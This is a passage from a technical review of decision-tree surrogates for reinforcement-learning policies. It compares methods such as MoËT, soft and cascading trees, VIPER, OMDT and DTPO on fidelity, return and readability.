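### A mixture of ordinary trees

*MoËT* (Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues, 2019) keeps the weighted sums but uses them only in a gate, which decides which of several ordinary decision trees, called experts, handles a state. The gate computes one weighted sum per expert and turns the sums into probabilities with a softmax. In the version meant for reading and verification, the gate selects only the expert with the highest sum, so each decision can be traced by comparing the weighted sums and then following one path through that expert's tree.

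The expert trees can't learn by gradient descent, so training alternates between two steps. The first fits each tree to all the examples, giving more weight to an example if the gate and the tree's own predictions suggest that the tree should handle it. The second adjusts the gate to fit the new trees. This procedure replaces CART inside VIPER's loop.

In one example, an agent on a grid should go left from every cell below the diagonal and right from every cell above it. An ordinary tree has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase, which took 9 nodes on a 5 × 5 grid and 21 on a 10 × 10 grid. The mixture needed one sloping line and two single-leaf experts, whatever the size of the grid.

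On cart-pole the best mixture was equally small. It amounted to one rule, which agreed with the teacher network in over 99% of states, compared with 97% for a VIPER tree of depth 6:

push right if 2.18 × cart position + 7.22 × cart velocity + 20.64 × pole angle + 25.33 × angular velocity > −1

The rule is short but easy to misread, because readers need to know how much each feature varies before they compare weights. Cart position has the smallest weight, but it can add more to the sum than the pole's angle. An episode can continue until the cart is 2.4 units from the centre, where position adds 5.2. The angle can add at most 4.3, because the episode ends when the pole tilts past 12 degrees, which is only 0.21 radians.

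Larger mixtures are harder to follow. Vasic and colleagues, who prioritize performance and verification, suggest that a person can easily work through a model with few features and a depth of up to 10. That may be true when following a single decision, but one expert of depth 10 can have 1,024 leaves. On LunarLander, the best mixture scored over 260 and the best VIPER tree about 215, while the network they copied scored 190.9. Both students therefore differ from their teacher, as HYDRAVIPER's traffic-light trees do.

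### Hardening and its cost

A soft tree can also be converted into an ordinary one. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced a hardening step for trees trained on reward, and *CDT* applied it to trees trained to imitate a policy. At each node, hardening keeps only the feature with the largest weight, divides the bias by that weight to get a threshold, and replaces the sigmoid with a yes-or-no test of that feature against the threshold.

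The ten-state table shows that hardening can keep the less useful feature. A soft node that had learned the teacher's rule exactly would test whether 5 × angle + angular velocity is positive. Hardening keeps the angle, because 5 is larger than 1, and leaves the test "angle > 0", which agrees with the teacher in seven of the ten states. The test "angular velocity > 0" would have agreed in nine. The choice also depends on the units. With the angle in degrees, its weight would be 0.087, and hardening would keep the angular velocity. The formula in *CDT* also picks the largest weight rather than the largest absolute weight, so taken literally it would pass over a feature with a large negative weight.

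The measured losses were large. The study reports fidelity as accuracy, and the maximum return on its version of cart-pole is 500. For the cascading trees, "2+2" means a feature tree and a decision tree, each of depth 2.

| Task | Tree | Accuracy before and after | Return before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Soft, depth 3 | 94.5% → 50.0% | 500 → 42.5 |
| CartPole | Cascading, 2+2 | 96.6% → 81.9% | 500 → 488.8 |
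| LunarLander | Soft, depth 4 | 85.4% → 54.8% | 58.2 → −237.1 |
| LunarLander | Soft, depth 7 | 88.9% → 62.7% | 194.2 → −233.4 |
| LunarLander | Cascading, 3+2 | 90.4% → 64.6% | 199.5 → 7.1 |

Deeper trees didn't help on cart-pole. The hardened soft trees of depths 2, 3 and 4 all had returns of about 40 and accuracies of about 50%, which is no better than guessing between two actions. On LunarLander, the standard deviations of the returns between runs were mostly above 100, but hardening turned a positive average return into a clearly negative one at every depth of soft tree.

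Hardening replaces probabilities with firm choices and weighted sums with single features. Most of the loss in performance probably comes from using single features. Frosst and Hinton lost little accuracy by following only the most probable path, and *CDT* reports that most nodes on such paths already had probabilities close to 1. Results from the cascading trees also support this explanation. After hardening, each of their decision tests uses one new feature that is still a weighted sum of the original ones, and the trees still played cart-pole almost perfectly.

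The losses therefore reflect this shortcut more than a limit of ordinary trees. The VIPER tree with 97% fidelity on cart-pole also tests one feature at a time. It copied a different teacher, so the comparison is rough, but the change of teacher is unlikely to explain a gap between 97% and 50%. Someone who wants an ordinary tree would do better to fit one directly to the teacher's data, or to harden the nodes during training so that gradient descent can compensate for the lost features.

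### Comparing imitators trained alike

Gradient descent starts from random weights, so two soft trees trained on the same data can end up with different tests. *CDT* measured how different. Its distance takes the normalised weight vectors l of one tree and x of another, finds the closest match for each vector in the other tree, and averages the results:

D(L, X) = ½ · average over x of min ‖l − x‖ + ½ · average over l of min ‖x − l‖

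Here ‖ ‖ is the sum of the absolute differences between two vectors. For example, if the absolute weights are scaled to sum to 1, the rule "5 × angle + velocity" becomes (0.83, 0.17) and "3 × angle + velocity" becomes (0.75, 0.25), so the distance between them is 0.17.

The study compared each imitator with others trained in the same way, with random trees and, on LunarLander, with the hand-written controller that had produced the training data:

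| Task | Tree | To another imitator | To a random tree | To the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Soft, depth 3 | 0.21 | 0.90 | – |
| CartPole | Cascading, 1+2 | 0.07 | 1.05 | – |
| CartPole | Cascading, 2+2 | 0.19 | 1.03 | – |
| LunarLander | Soft, depth 4 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| LunarLander | Cascading, 2+2 | 0.63 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| LunarLander | Cascading, 3+3 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

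The researchers also compared the feature importances of three LunarLander trees of depth 5 over one recorded episode. The importances differed considerably between trees, although the trees matched the teacher in 95.9%, 97.9% and 97.8% of test states. The researchers concluded from these differences and the losses from hardening that tree imitators of this kind are unsuitable for interpreting the original agent.

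### How far the conclusion holds

Different weights can produce similar behaviour. The rules "5 × angle + velocity" and "3 × angle + velocity" choose the same action in nine of the ten table states and differ only in state 9, the near toss-up. If the three LunarLander trees were tested on the same states, any two of them must have agreed in at least 93.7% of those states, because two trees can differ only where at least one of them differs from the teacher.

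The distance can also overstate how much two trees differ. Reversing the signs of a node's weights and swapping its two branches leaves the tree's behaviour unchanged, but puts the old and new weights as far apart as they can be. The distance can understate differences too, because it doesn't depend on where a node sits in the tree or what the leaves contain.

The importances are stronger evidence for the study's conclusion. The study calculated them in three ways, one of which uses the gradient, which measures how the tree's output responds to a small change in each feature. Swapping branches doesn't affect the gradient, but the gradients differed between runs. Trees that nearly always chose the same action therefore differed in which features their choices depended on. Correlated features may be the reason, as they probably were for the cart-pole controller that relied on the cart's position.

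The last column of the table is more worrying than the one the researchers emphasise. On LunarLander, the imitators were much closer to each other than to the teacher, and by this measure they were hardly closer to the teacher than to random trees. The largest cascading tree was slightly further from the teacher than from random trees. Even perfect agreement between runs would not have shown that the trees had found the teacher's tests.

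All the teachers in these experiments were hand-written rules, so the study never tested deep networks, which its conclusion is about. Hand-written rules should be easier to imitate in one respect. The LunarLander controller can be written as a tree with weighted sums, a form the imitators could also take, but they failed to reproduce it, though they were not always large enough to do so. However, rules provide only a chosen action, while a network can also provide probabilities or Q-values, which narrow down the trees that fit. It is an open question whether this would make imitators of a network more alike, and the same experiment could answer it with a network as the teacher.

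The conclusion is convincing for a reader who has trained only one tree and wants to know which features the teacher uses. It is less convincing for a reader who wants to predict the teacher's actions in familiar states, where any of the imitators would do about equally well. Disagreement between imitators can even be useful. Vasic and colleagues note that a solver can search for inputs on which two models differ. If two trees give different accounts of the teacher, running the teacher on such an input will show that at least one of them predicts the wrong action there.

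### Making extraction repeatable

Ordinary trees also vary between runs, mainly because each run draws a different sample of states. In 2017, Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same model and measured the share of corresponding nodes with exactly the same feature and threshold. Like Trepan, their algorithm generates new inputs for every node and has the teacher label them. With 2,000 inputs per node, 52% of the nodes matched, compared with 22% for an older method that generates inputs less efficiently. With 20,000, the figures were 67% and 25%.

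The teacher in that test was a random forest that predicts diabetes from 384 features. These are mostly diagnoses and prescriptions that a patient either has or doesn't have, so comparing exact thresholds is reasonable. In cart-pole, two trees could count as different because one splits on a velocity at 0.101 and the other splits on the same velocity at 0.102. Bastani and colleagues also prove that their trees converge as the number of inputs grows, provided that no two splits are tied. But the theorem concerns the trees' outputs, so it doesn't guarantee that their splits will match.

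Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, aim directly at the tests. Before accepting a split, their method estimates how likely a fresh sample would be to favour a different one, and it keeps generating inputs until that risk is small. The number of inputs needed is roughly

n > 2z²s² / d²

where d is the difference in quality between the two best splits, s measures how much that difference varies from one input to the next, and z depends on the accepted risk (1.64 for 5%). With s = 0.5 and d = 0.01, the method needs about 13,500 inputs. With d = 0.001, it needs 1.35 million. Near-ties are common, so the method stops at a fixed maximum and accepts the split that is ahead.

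In their view, a tree meant to explain the teacher needs a reproducible structure, but a tree that replaces the teacher doesn't.

A later method compares whole trees instead of single splits. Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, generate 100 candidate trees, group those that test the same features in the same places, and enlarge the sample until one group reliably wins. They ran the extraction 100 times on each of two medical datasets, with trees of depth 3. The method raised the share of runs that produced the most common structure from 44% to 100% on one dataset and from 11% to 94% on the other. *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-box Machine Learning Models* (2022) argues that the theory was still incomplete because earlier work had not settled when the splits converge.

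The teachers in the 2022 experiments were also random forests, and policies add difficulties. The methods need a fixed source of inputs. A simulator can provide one, because the teacher can play as many episodes as the test requires. States that reach deep nodes may still be rare. DAgger and VIPER lack a fixed source because the states in each round depend on the trees from earlier rounds. A small difference between two early trees can therefore lead to different training tables, and no test on a single table would detect this.

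Policies also have many states in which several actions are equally good. In an example from Nowé's talk, an agent has to reach the top right corner of a 20 × 20 grid, and in most cells going up and going right are equally good. When the researchers labelled each cell with one of its best actions at random, a standard rule learner produced a patchwork of rules that reflected the random labels. A version that accepted any of the best actions as correct produced two rules: go right, and at the right-hand edge go up. When the agent also had to avoid a patch of mud in the middle, this version produced seven rules. The "either" label that Craven suggested for the lift controller would have a similar effect. Both approaches require Q-values or some other record of which actions are tied.

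Another way to remove the variation is to calculate the tree from the network's weights instead of fitting it to samples. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) does this for piecewise linear networks, a common type. The resulting tree matches the network exactly, but it has to reproduce every linear piece, so it can easily be too large to read.

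For small fitted trees, a larger sample removes only the differences between runs that are due to chance. If the sampled states keep the proportions of the ten-state table, CART will put angular velocity in the top test however large the sample is. A three-node tree will then be the same in every run but will still leave out the angle, which the teacher uses in every decision.

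## What a small tree cannot copy

Only a larger tree can capture what a three-node tree leaves out, and it may have to be much larger. An ordinary tree approximates a weighted sum of features in steps, like the staircase along a grid's diagonal, and a close approximation needs many steps.

Suppose two features, x and y, are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a teacher policy pushes right whenever y is greater than x. A tree can cut the square into k vertical strips of equal width and test y once in each, which takes 2k leaves. Within each strip, the teacher's threshold for y rises by 1/k while the tree's stays at the midpoint, so the two disagree on 1/(4k) of the states. To agree on 99% of states, the tree needs 25 strips, or 50 leaves. If there is a third feature, z, with the same spread, and the teacher pushes right whenever z exceeds the average of x and y, the same method needs a 17 ×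 17 grid over x and y, or 578 leaves, for 99% agreement. A better layout might save some leaves, but it is hard to avoid needing more with each extra feature.

The guarantees for imitation offer little reassurance here, since they weaken or fail once the student can't represent the teacher.

### Copying a policy and solving a task

A tree that only has to perform well can avoid much of this detail. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a small maze. A robot starts in the bottom left corner, and each move has a 10% chance of taking it to an unintended neighbouring cell. The best policy reaches the exit in 12.8 steps on average, and the smallest tree that represents it has depth 4. The best tree of depth 2 takes 13.3 steps. It steers the robot away from a staircase-shaped part of the maze, where a tree needs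 many tests to choose good moves, and it chooses poor moves if the robot ends up there anyway.

Explaining a network is a mapping problem, in which someone has a particular policy and wants a small tree that represents it. Replacing the network is a synthesis problem, in which someone wants the best policy that a tree of a given depth can represent.

Copying a policy and matching its performance can require trees of very different sizes. For one of the researchers' benchmark tasks, which has about a million states, dtControl, a program that converts a given policy into a tree, needed about 393,000 tests to represent one optimal policy. The researchers' own program, dtPaynt, found a tree with a single leaf that does equally well. It always takes the same action, and chooses at random wherever that action isn't available. Nearly all the complexity of the larger tree came from the particular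 policy it copied, not from the task. A neural network may well contain this kind of complexity, and a faithful tree has to reproduce it.

### Computing the best tree of a given size

In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, Vos and Verwer solve the synthesis problem exactly for small tasks. Their method, OMDT, needs a complete description of the task: every state, action, reward and transition probability. It builds on a standard way of finding an optimal policy by linear programming. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted by γ. The program maximises

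Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a)

subject to one condition for each state s:

Σ x(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) · x(s′, a′)

The left-hand side adds up all visits to s. This sum must equal the probability of starting in s plus the discounted arrivals from other states.

OMDT then restricts the policy to a tree. Binary variables choose a feature and threshold for each test and an action for each leaf. Constraints route each state s to a leaf and force x(s, a) to zero unless a is the action chosen for that leaf. A solver searches the possible trees, tracking the best return found so far and an upper bound on the return of any other tree. Once these are within 0.01% of each other, the solver has proved that no tree of the same size does better by more than that margin.

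The variables x count visits under the tree's own policy, so a state that the tree never reaches adds nothing to the total. Using a leaf for such a state doesn't improve the solver's result, but an imitation learner may use several.

Vos and Verwer compared OMDT with VIPER on 13 tasks, using trees of depth 3, which have at most seven tests and eight leaves. They gave VIPER the best teacher possible, an exact optimal policy with its exact Q-values. The table shows seven of the tasks, with returns scaled so that 0 matches random actions and 1 matches the unrestricted optimal policy.

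| Task | States | VIPER | OMDT, 5 minutes | OMDT, 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake 4 × 4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Frozen lake 8 × 8 | 64 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Frozen lake 12 × 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiger and antelope | 626 | −0.10 | −0.17 | 0.52 |
| 3D navigation | 125 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2,424 | 0.80 | −0.06 | 0.43 |

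After two hours, OMDT beat VIPER on eight of the 13 tasks, tied on three and lost on two. It came close to the unrestricted optimum on eight tasks, so seven tests are often enough for a small task. In 3D navigation, dtControl needed 68 tests to copy the optimal policy exactly, while OMDT's tree earned the same return with seven.

The solver proved its tree optimal on only seven tasks within the two-hour limit. On tic-tac-toe, the largest task, its tree still performed much worse than VIPER's when time ran out.

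### Eight leaves on a frozen lake

In the frozen lake task, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal without falling into holes. The ice is slippery, so each move takes the agent in the intended direction or to either side with equal probability. On the 12 × 12 grid, the optimal teacher often passes through the right-hand part. VIPER's tree uses some of its eight leaves to copy the teacher there, but an agent controlled by that tree never gets there. It falls into holes on the left, and the tree has no remaining leaves for avoiding them. An agent controlled by OMDT's tree avoids those holes. OMDT's solver hadn't finished this task after two hours, so an even better tree of the same size may exist.

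VIPER also trains on states that its own trees reach, which should reduce this waste, but its training data still includes states visited by the teacher and by earlier trees. That is probably why the final tree still has leaves for states it never visits.

OMDT's tree is clearly the better controller, with a return of 0.68 against 0.19. But the other tree's leaves on the right may be useful to someone who wants to understand the teacher, because they describe a region where the teacher often goes. OMDT's tree gets a higher return partly by leaving that region out. The returns don't show which tree agrees with the teacher more often.

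VIPER's low score on XOR has a different cause. In XOR, the right action depends on whether exactly one of two coordinates is large. A seven-test tree earns the full return, so a small tree can represent what the teacher does. CART misses this tree because it chooses splits greedily, and any single split leaves the actions on both sides about as mixed as before. A poor surrogate therefore does not prove that the teacher is too complex for a tree of that size.

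The lake result also depends on the size limit. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, a later study by the same researchers, used VIPER to copy a deep Q-network into trees of up to 16 leaves, twice the earlier limit. On the 12 × 12 lake, the trees had an average undiscounted return of 0.62, compared with 0.64 for the network, so the larger limit was apparently enough to keep nearly all of that network's success.

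### Training the tree on reward

OMDT requires explicit transition probabilities and becomes slow on large tasks. Other methods also train the tree on reward but search differently.

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) makes the choice of tests part of the task. The policy receives only a lower and an upper bound for each feature of the state, and these start as far apart as possible. At each step it can either test whether a feature is below some value, which tightens the bounds and incurs a small penalty, or take an ordinary action, which resets the bounds. Any policy that depends only on the bounds is a decision tree, with ordinary actions as its leaves. A neural network can therefore learn the policy, and researchers can extract a tree that matches it exactly.

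One test used a road with three lanes, one of them slower but free of potholes. Trees trained for reward with a version of PPO earned an average of 45.39 out of a maximum of 50, with a mean depth of 1.04. VIPER's trees earned 46.30 with a mean depth of 6. Under a tight depth limit, the reward-trained trees kept to the slow lane, while VIPER's trees still imitated a teacher they couldn't represent and earned less.

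Hiding the state makes learning harder. *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs* (2023) treats the wrapped task as a partially observable problem and shows that it can be recast as fully observable when the underlying task is supervised learning.

*Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* introduces DTPO, which adapts policy gradients to ordinary trees. DTPO starts with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability. In each round, it runs the current policy for 10,000 steps and estimates which actions turned out better than expected. It then calculates slightly improved action probabilities for each visited state and grows a new tree to predict them. It keeps the new tree only if the training objective improves. After 1,500 rounds, each leaf of the final tree takes its most probable action.

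In a game where a tiger must catch an antelope on a 5 × 5 grid, DTPO's 16-leaf trees scored a perfect 1.00. VIPER's scored 0.27, because the Q-network they copied scored only 0.19. But on the 12 × 12 lake, DTPO scored 0.15 and VIPER 0.62. A PPO network scored 0.01 there, so the difficulty seems to come from learning from a reward the agent rarely reaches rather than from the trees.

*SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) returns to exact optimisation but divides it into rounds. Each round calculates the value of every state under the current tree, then searches for the tree that makes the best one-step choices given those values. With the values fixed, the program can handle the states in parallel. On a network-protocol task with 4,093 states, OMDT reached a return of 0.049 in an hour. SPOT reached 0.638 when it started from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes, but did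 no better than random actions when it started from scratch.

Its gains elsewhere were mostly small, and on the tiger task the same combination scored 0.653 against OMDT's 0.813. In theory, each round should weight a state by how often the current tree visits it. The experiments used a weight of 1 for every state for simplicity, so SPOT may have wasted leaves on unvisited states, much as VIPER did on the lake.

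SYMPOL, from *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024), trains an ordinary tree with PPO from the start, which avoids the losses of converting a soft tree into a hard one. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) consistently ranks it among the best readable policies on a set of control tasks.

All these methods can produce a better tree policy, but they don't explain an existing network because they don't use one. In the maze, anyone who used the depth-2 tree to explain the optimal policy would be wrong about what that policy does on the staircase. Xiong and colleagues use the term "imitation gap" to mean that the best readable policy may behave differently from the best policy overall. This is a good reason to drop the teacher when choosing a controller, but dropping it doesn't help an investigator who has to explain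 a network already in use.

### Size and return in recent distillation

Two recent studies measured how much of a network's performance on standard benchmarks small trees keep. In a 2026 study of pruning, Ringer and Tokic fitted a tree of up to 1,024 leaves to state-action pairs from each of ten trained networks.

| Task | Network's return | Tree's return |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −84 | −86 |
| CartPole | 500 | 488 |
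| MountainCar | −101 | −102 |
| LunarLander | 149 | 233 |
| Half-cheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The trees kept almost all of the return on the first three tasks but only 56% on half-cheetah and 46% on Walker2d. Ringer and Tokic think the limit on leaves probably caused the loss. Training the trees only on the teacher's states may also have contributed. A DAgger loop with the same limit would show how much of the loss is due to size.

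On LunarLander the tree beat its teacher network by 84 points. The paper suggests that the network was overfitted and that the simpler policy generalises better. Whatever the reason, a gain this large means that the tree, like the traffic-light trees, does not accurately describe the network it was trained to copy.

They then pruned the trees in three ways. The most successful method removes the tests that the tree uses least often, runs the smaller tree, and restores the tests if the return has fallen too far. This check is necessary because some rarely used tests are crucial. In most tasks, the return stayed fairly steady until the tree shrank to a certain size, then dropped sharply. In LunarLander with continuous controls, the average return was 236.5 with 1,024 leaves, 136.8 with 121 and 206.4 with 32. Returns varied by 90 to 160 points around these averages, so part of the dip at 121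 leaves may be noise.

Pruning by return makes the tree easier to read, but each accepted cut can also make the tree behave less like the network. The procedure doesn't detect this, although measuring the tree's agreement with the network after each cut would be easy.

### Stand-ins for human readers

Ringer and Tokic measured readability by the number of leaves and left tests with people for later. They acknowledge that a large tree with clear features might be easier to understand than a small one with obscure features. Kohler and colleagues looked for measures that work across all the types of small policy they had distilled, from trees to tiny neural networks.

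They used the time a policy takes to compute one action as a proxy for the effort of working out a single decision by hand, and the policy's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it. Before measuring, they rewrote every policy as a plain Python program that spells out each operation. Without this step, policies of the same type got almost identical scores even when one had many times more parameters than another.

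Trees made decisions quickly, because each decision follows only one path through the tree. However, a small neural network could score better than a tree with a similar number of parameters. The type of policy that best balanced readability and return varied by task, with a neural network best on LunarLander and a tree best on Pong.

The small policies almost always matched their teachers on classic control tasks, but on average they fell short on simulated robots and Atari games. None of them solved Seaquest, an Atari game described by 180 numbers. Of the task properties used to predict readability, the number of state features was the most important on both measures.

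The researchers consider the measures valid because the resulting rankings agree with earlier studies of human readers, for example in rating trees above models built from equations, but this support is indirect. Time and bytes measure how much there is to read, and a short program can still test a quantity that means nothing to its reader. Because the study compared readability with return, it doesn't show how much readable policies reveal about their teachers.

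### The dispute over scale

Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) argue in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* that methods such as DAgger and VIPER scale poorly when a surrogate has to cover all of a complex model. They recommend studying the network directly, for instance by tracing which inputs influenced a decision or by altering the network's internal activity and watching what changes. Their position paper includes no experiments, and they admit that direct methods can create illusions of their own and often yield measures with little predictive power.

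Seaquest and the walking robots support their doubts about extraction, as do the drone policies in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*. High fidelity to those policies required about 1,800 tests per drone and features designed by experts. Raising the maximum depth from 15 to 20 increased the number of tests to about 4,200. The drones' networks were also unusually easy to copy because they exchanged messages from a fixed list. Fidelity was 12 to 14 percentage points lower for networks that sent continuous signals.

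Andriushchenko and colleagues show that a large state space doesn't by itself require a large tree. For a communication protocol with 1.5 million states, dtControl produced a tree with 236 tests. They replaced its branches one at a time with smaller ones, which reduced the tree to 22 tests and lost at most 1% of the optimal performance. For a harder task with only 23,000 states, the same procedure reduced the tree from 841 tests to 452, which is still far too many to read.

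This shows that some very large tasks have simple solutions, but a trained network may have found a complicated one, so the result doesn't refute the argument about complex models. A curve of fidelity against tree size for a large network would be more relevant evidence. If fidelity stayed low until the tree had thousands of leaves, Poupart and colleagues would be right about that network, even if a much smaller tree could solve the same task.

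A surrogate can cover only part of the state space. Deproost and colleagues point out that a policy may be simple over large parts of that space and complicated in a few others, so a single model of fixed complexity is too complex for some regions and too simple for others. A tree fitted only to a lander's final approach, for example, might be short and accurate. Readers would need to know exactly where that phase begins, because the tree's rules could be badly wrong outside it.

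## What each method needs from the model it explains

Whether someone can fit a surrogate to all or part of a policy also depends on what they can get from the teacher. The training algorithm mostly doesn't restrict which extraction method they can use, despite a common complaint that each method works with only one kind of model. Ringer and Tokic used a single procedure to turn networks trained with PPO, DQN, SAC and TD3 into trees. On a simulated swimming robot, the tree and its TD3 teacher both had a return of 355. A tree also matched its SAC teacher on continuous Mountain Car, but another tree fell far short of its SAC teacher on half-cheetah, so the training algorithm can't explain the difference.

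The methods differ more in which of the teacher's outputs they use, and in whether the teacher and its environment must still be available. The table below includes three methods this report has not yet described. *Learning Tree Interpretation from Object Representation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) introduced RAMi, which learns to find objects in a game's images and builds a tree on them. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) introduced EXPLAIN, which fits a linear policy to stored episodes. *ProtoX* (Ragodos, Lin and colleagues, 2022) explains actions by comparing the current image with typical examples.

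A live query is a request for the teacher's output in a state missing from the recording. A method needs a simulator if the surrogate or the teacher has to act during training. The entries describe each method as its developers used it.

| Method | Output used | Live queries | Simulator | Discrete actions only | Readable inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree cloned from recordings | Chosen actions | No | No | No | Yes |
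| DAgger with a tree | Chosen actions | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| VIPER | Chosen actions, Q-values or log-probabilities | Yes | Yes | For the weights | Yes |
| Linear model U-tree | Q-values | In active play | In active play | Yes | Yes, for a readable tree |
| Soft tree | Action probabilities | No | No | Yes | Less so, since weights can form an image |
| Cascading tree | Chosen actions | No | No | Yes | Yes |
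| Linear functions around reference points | Chosen actions, Q-function | No | Optional | No | Yes |
| RAMi | Advantages | For "what if" tests | No | Yes | No, learns objects |
| EXPLAIN | Q-values, action probabilities | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| ProtoX | Chosen actions | No | No | Yes | No, shows examples |

None of these methods uses the network's weights, but the exact conversion of a piecewise linear network into a tree does, so it works only on networks of that type.

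### Requirements with a way round

DAgger needs to query the teacher live because its training data includes states that only the tree reaches, and recordings of the teacher have no labels for those states. A linear model U-tree needs the teacher's Q-values because it learns to reproduce them. *XDQN* (2023) explains that the U-tree needs these values even when it learns from stored experience.

Other entries make a method easier to use but are not strictly required. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists VIPER among the methods that work only with discrete actions. VIPER's weight depends on the worst available action, which is hard to find when the action is a force that can take any value, rather than one of two pushes. But trees can output forces, as the half-cheetah tree of Bastani and colleagues did, and a researcher could estimate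 the worst action by testing a sample of forces.

VIPER can also work without the teacher's Q-values if the simulator can restart from a chosen state. To measure the effect of a wrong push, a researcher runs the simulator twice from the same state. In one run the teacher acts throughout, and in the other it takes over after one wrong push. The difference in return, averaged over repeats if the environment is random, is the loss that VIPER uses. VIPER needs a simulator anyway, so the extra runs only add computing time.

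Fitting a U-tree to measured returns instead of the DQN's value estimates would change what the tree explains. A DQN takes the action with the highest estimated value, even if the estimate is wrong, so a tree that copies the estimates describes the basis for the DQN's choices. A tree fitted to measured returns would describe the results of those choices instead.

Deproost and colleagues' method uses linear functions around reference points. It requires the teacher's critic, a network that estimates Q-values, although they call the method model-agnostic. TD3 trains such a critic, but PPO normally trains only a value function V. Deproost and colleagues also tested a version that avoids the need for a critic by placing its reference points at random. This version needs only recorded states and actions, but its surrogates are larger.

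### Log-probabilities in place of Q-values

Teachers trained with policy gradients have no Q-values, so Bastani and colleagues replace Q(s, a) with log π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. They trained the toy Pong teacher with policy gradients.

The substitution comes from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the agent earns a bonus for keeping its choices random. The bonus is the entropy of the action probabilities multiplied by a constant τ, the temperature. The best policy for reward and bonus together satisfies

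log π(a | s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ

V(s) is the same for every action, so it cancels when VIPER subtracts the worst action's value from the best one's. If the teacher takes its most probable action, the weight becomes

weight(s) = log(highest action probability / lowest action probability)

This equals the cost of the worst action divided by τ. Dividing every weight by the same number doesn't change how often VIPER picks each state, so in theory nothing is lost. (Q and V here include future bonuses as well as rewards, which makes them slightly different from the usual ones.)

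The formula holds only if training included the bonus and came close to the best policy under it. In the earlier pool of 1,000 cart-pole states, a wrong push lowers the return by 1 in the 990 easy states and by 195 in the ten critical states. For the formula to hold with τ = 10, the network would have to choose the better push about 52% of the time in the easy states and the wrong push only about three times in a billion in the critical states. The weights would then be 0.1 and 19.5, and the critical states would make up about 66% of the training table, the same share as with true Q-values.

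Without the bonus, ordinary policy-gradient training keeps raising the probability of the better action, however small its advantage, so the network could end up giving that action a 99% probability in both kinds of state. Both weights would then be log 99, or about 4.6, and the critical states would make up only 1% of the table, as in plain DAgger.

The problem can get worse because a good policy rarely visits critical states, so training adjusts the action probabilities there only a few times. If those probabilities are still 70% and 30%, VIPER gives these states a weight of log(70/30), or about 0.85, and their share of the training data falls to about 0.2%. VIPER would then train CART on fewer critical states than DAgger does.

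These probabilities are invented, and nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often the problem occurs. The toy Pong and cart-pole trees both earned the maximum return, but those tasks are easy. A researcher can check the substitute by measuring how much some wrong actions reduce the return in the simulator and comparing those losses with the log-probabilities. Liu, Sun and colleagues mention another estimate of the advantage for teachers that also have a value function: r + V(s′) − V(s), the reward plus the change in value. A recording gives this estimate only for the action taken, but a researcher with a simulator can try every action for one step.

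### Choosing features by hand

A tree can split on any number, including a pixel's brightness, but a test such as "pixel 3,207 > 0.4" means little to a reader. Designers therefore usually supply named quantities. Bastani and colleagues did this for Pong. They consider it reasonable for safety-critical systems because most verification needs a model of the environment that uses the same quantities.

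The choice of features limits what a reader can learn from the tree. In the drone study, *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, 18% of the tests used the distance to the nearest target, 12% the number of neighbours in communication range and 9% the distance to the boundary. The researchers treat this breakdown as a record that an auditor can follow. It shows which of the 50 designed features best separate the drones' actions, but the networks may combine their raw observations in some other way.

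Some game-playing systems instead use a separate deep network to extract objects, and *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* names several of these extractors. The tree's tests then have readable names but are only as accurate as the extractor. The Atari trees in *ReShap* avoid a separate extractor by splitting on 16 features computed by a neural network, but those features are numbered rather than named.

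Bewley and colleagues tested what happens when the designer picks the wrong features. They assumed an observer who sees the traffic and each car's acceleration but not the controller. They wrote eight basic operations, such as finding the next vehicle ahead or subtracting one speed from another, and combined them up to six deep to produce 308 candidate features. They used a version of CART to select among these, with a penalty that grew with the error in predicted acceleration. Pruning then removed most of the features.

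One of the two controllers was itself a tree, with 39 leaves and six features, all among the 308 candidates. Except in heavily pruned trees, giving the learner those six in advance improved its accuracy by less than 0.25%, so searching through hundreds of irrelevant features had little effect on accuracy.

Another tree received the distance, angle, speed and heading of nearby vehicles, as seen from the car. These features might seem sensible to someone who didn't know the task, but they included no information about junctions. This tree was less accurate than the others and performed very badly when it drove. It is therefore safer to provide many candidate features than a few plausible ones.

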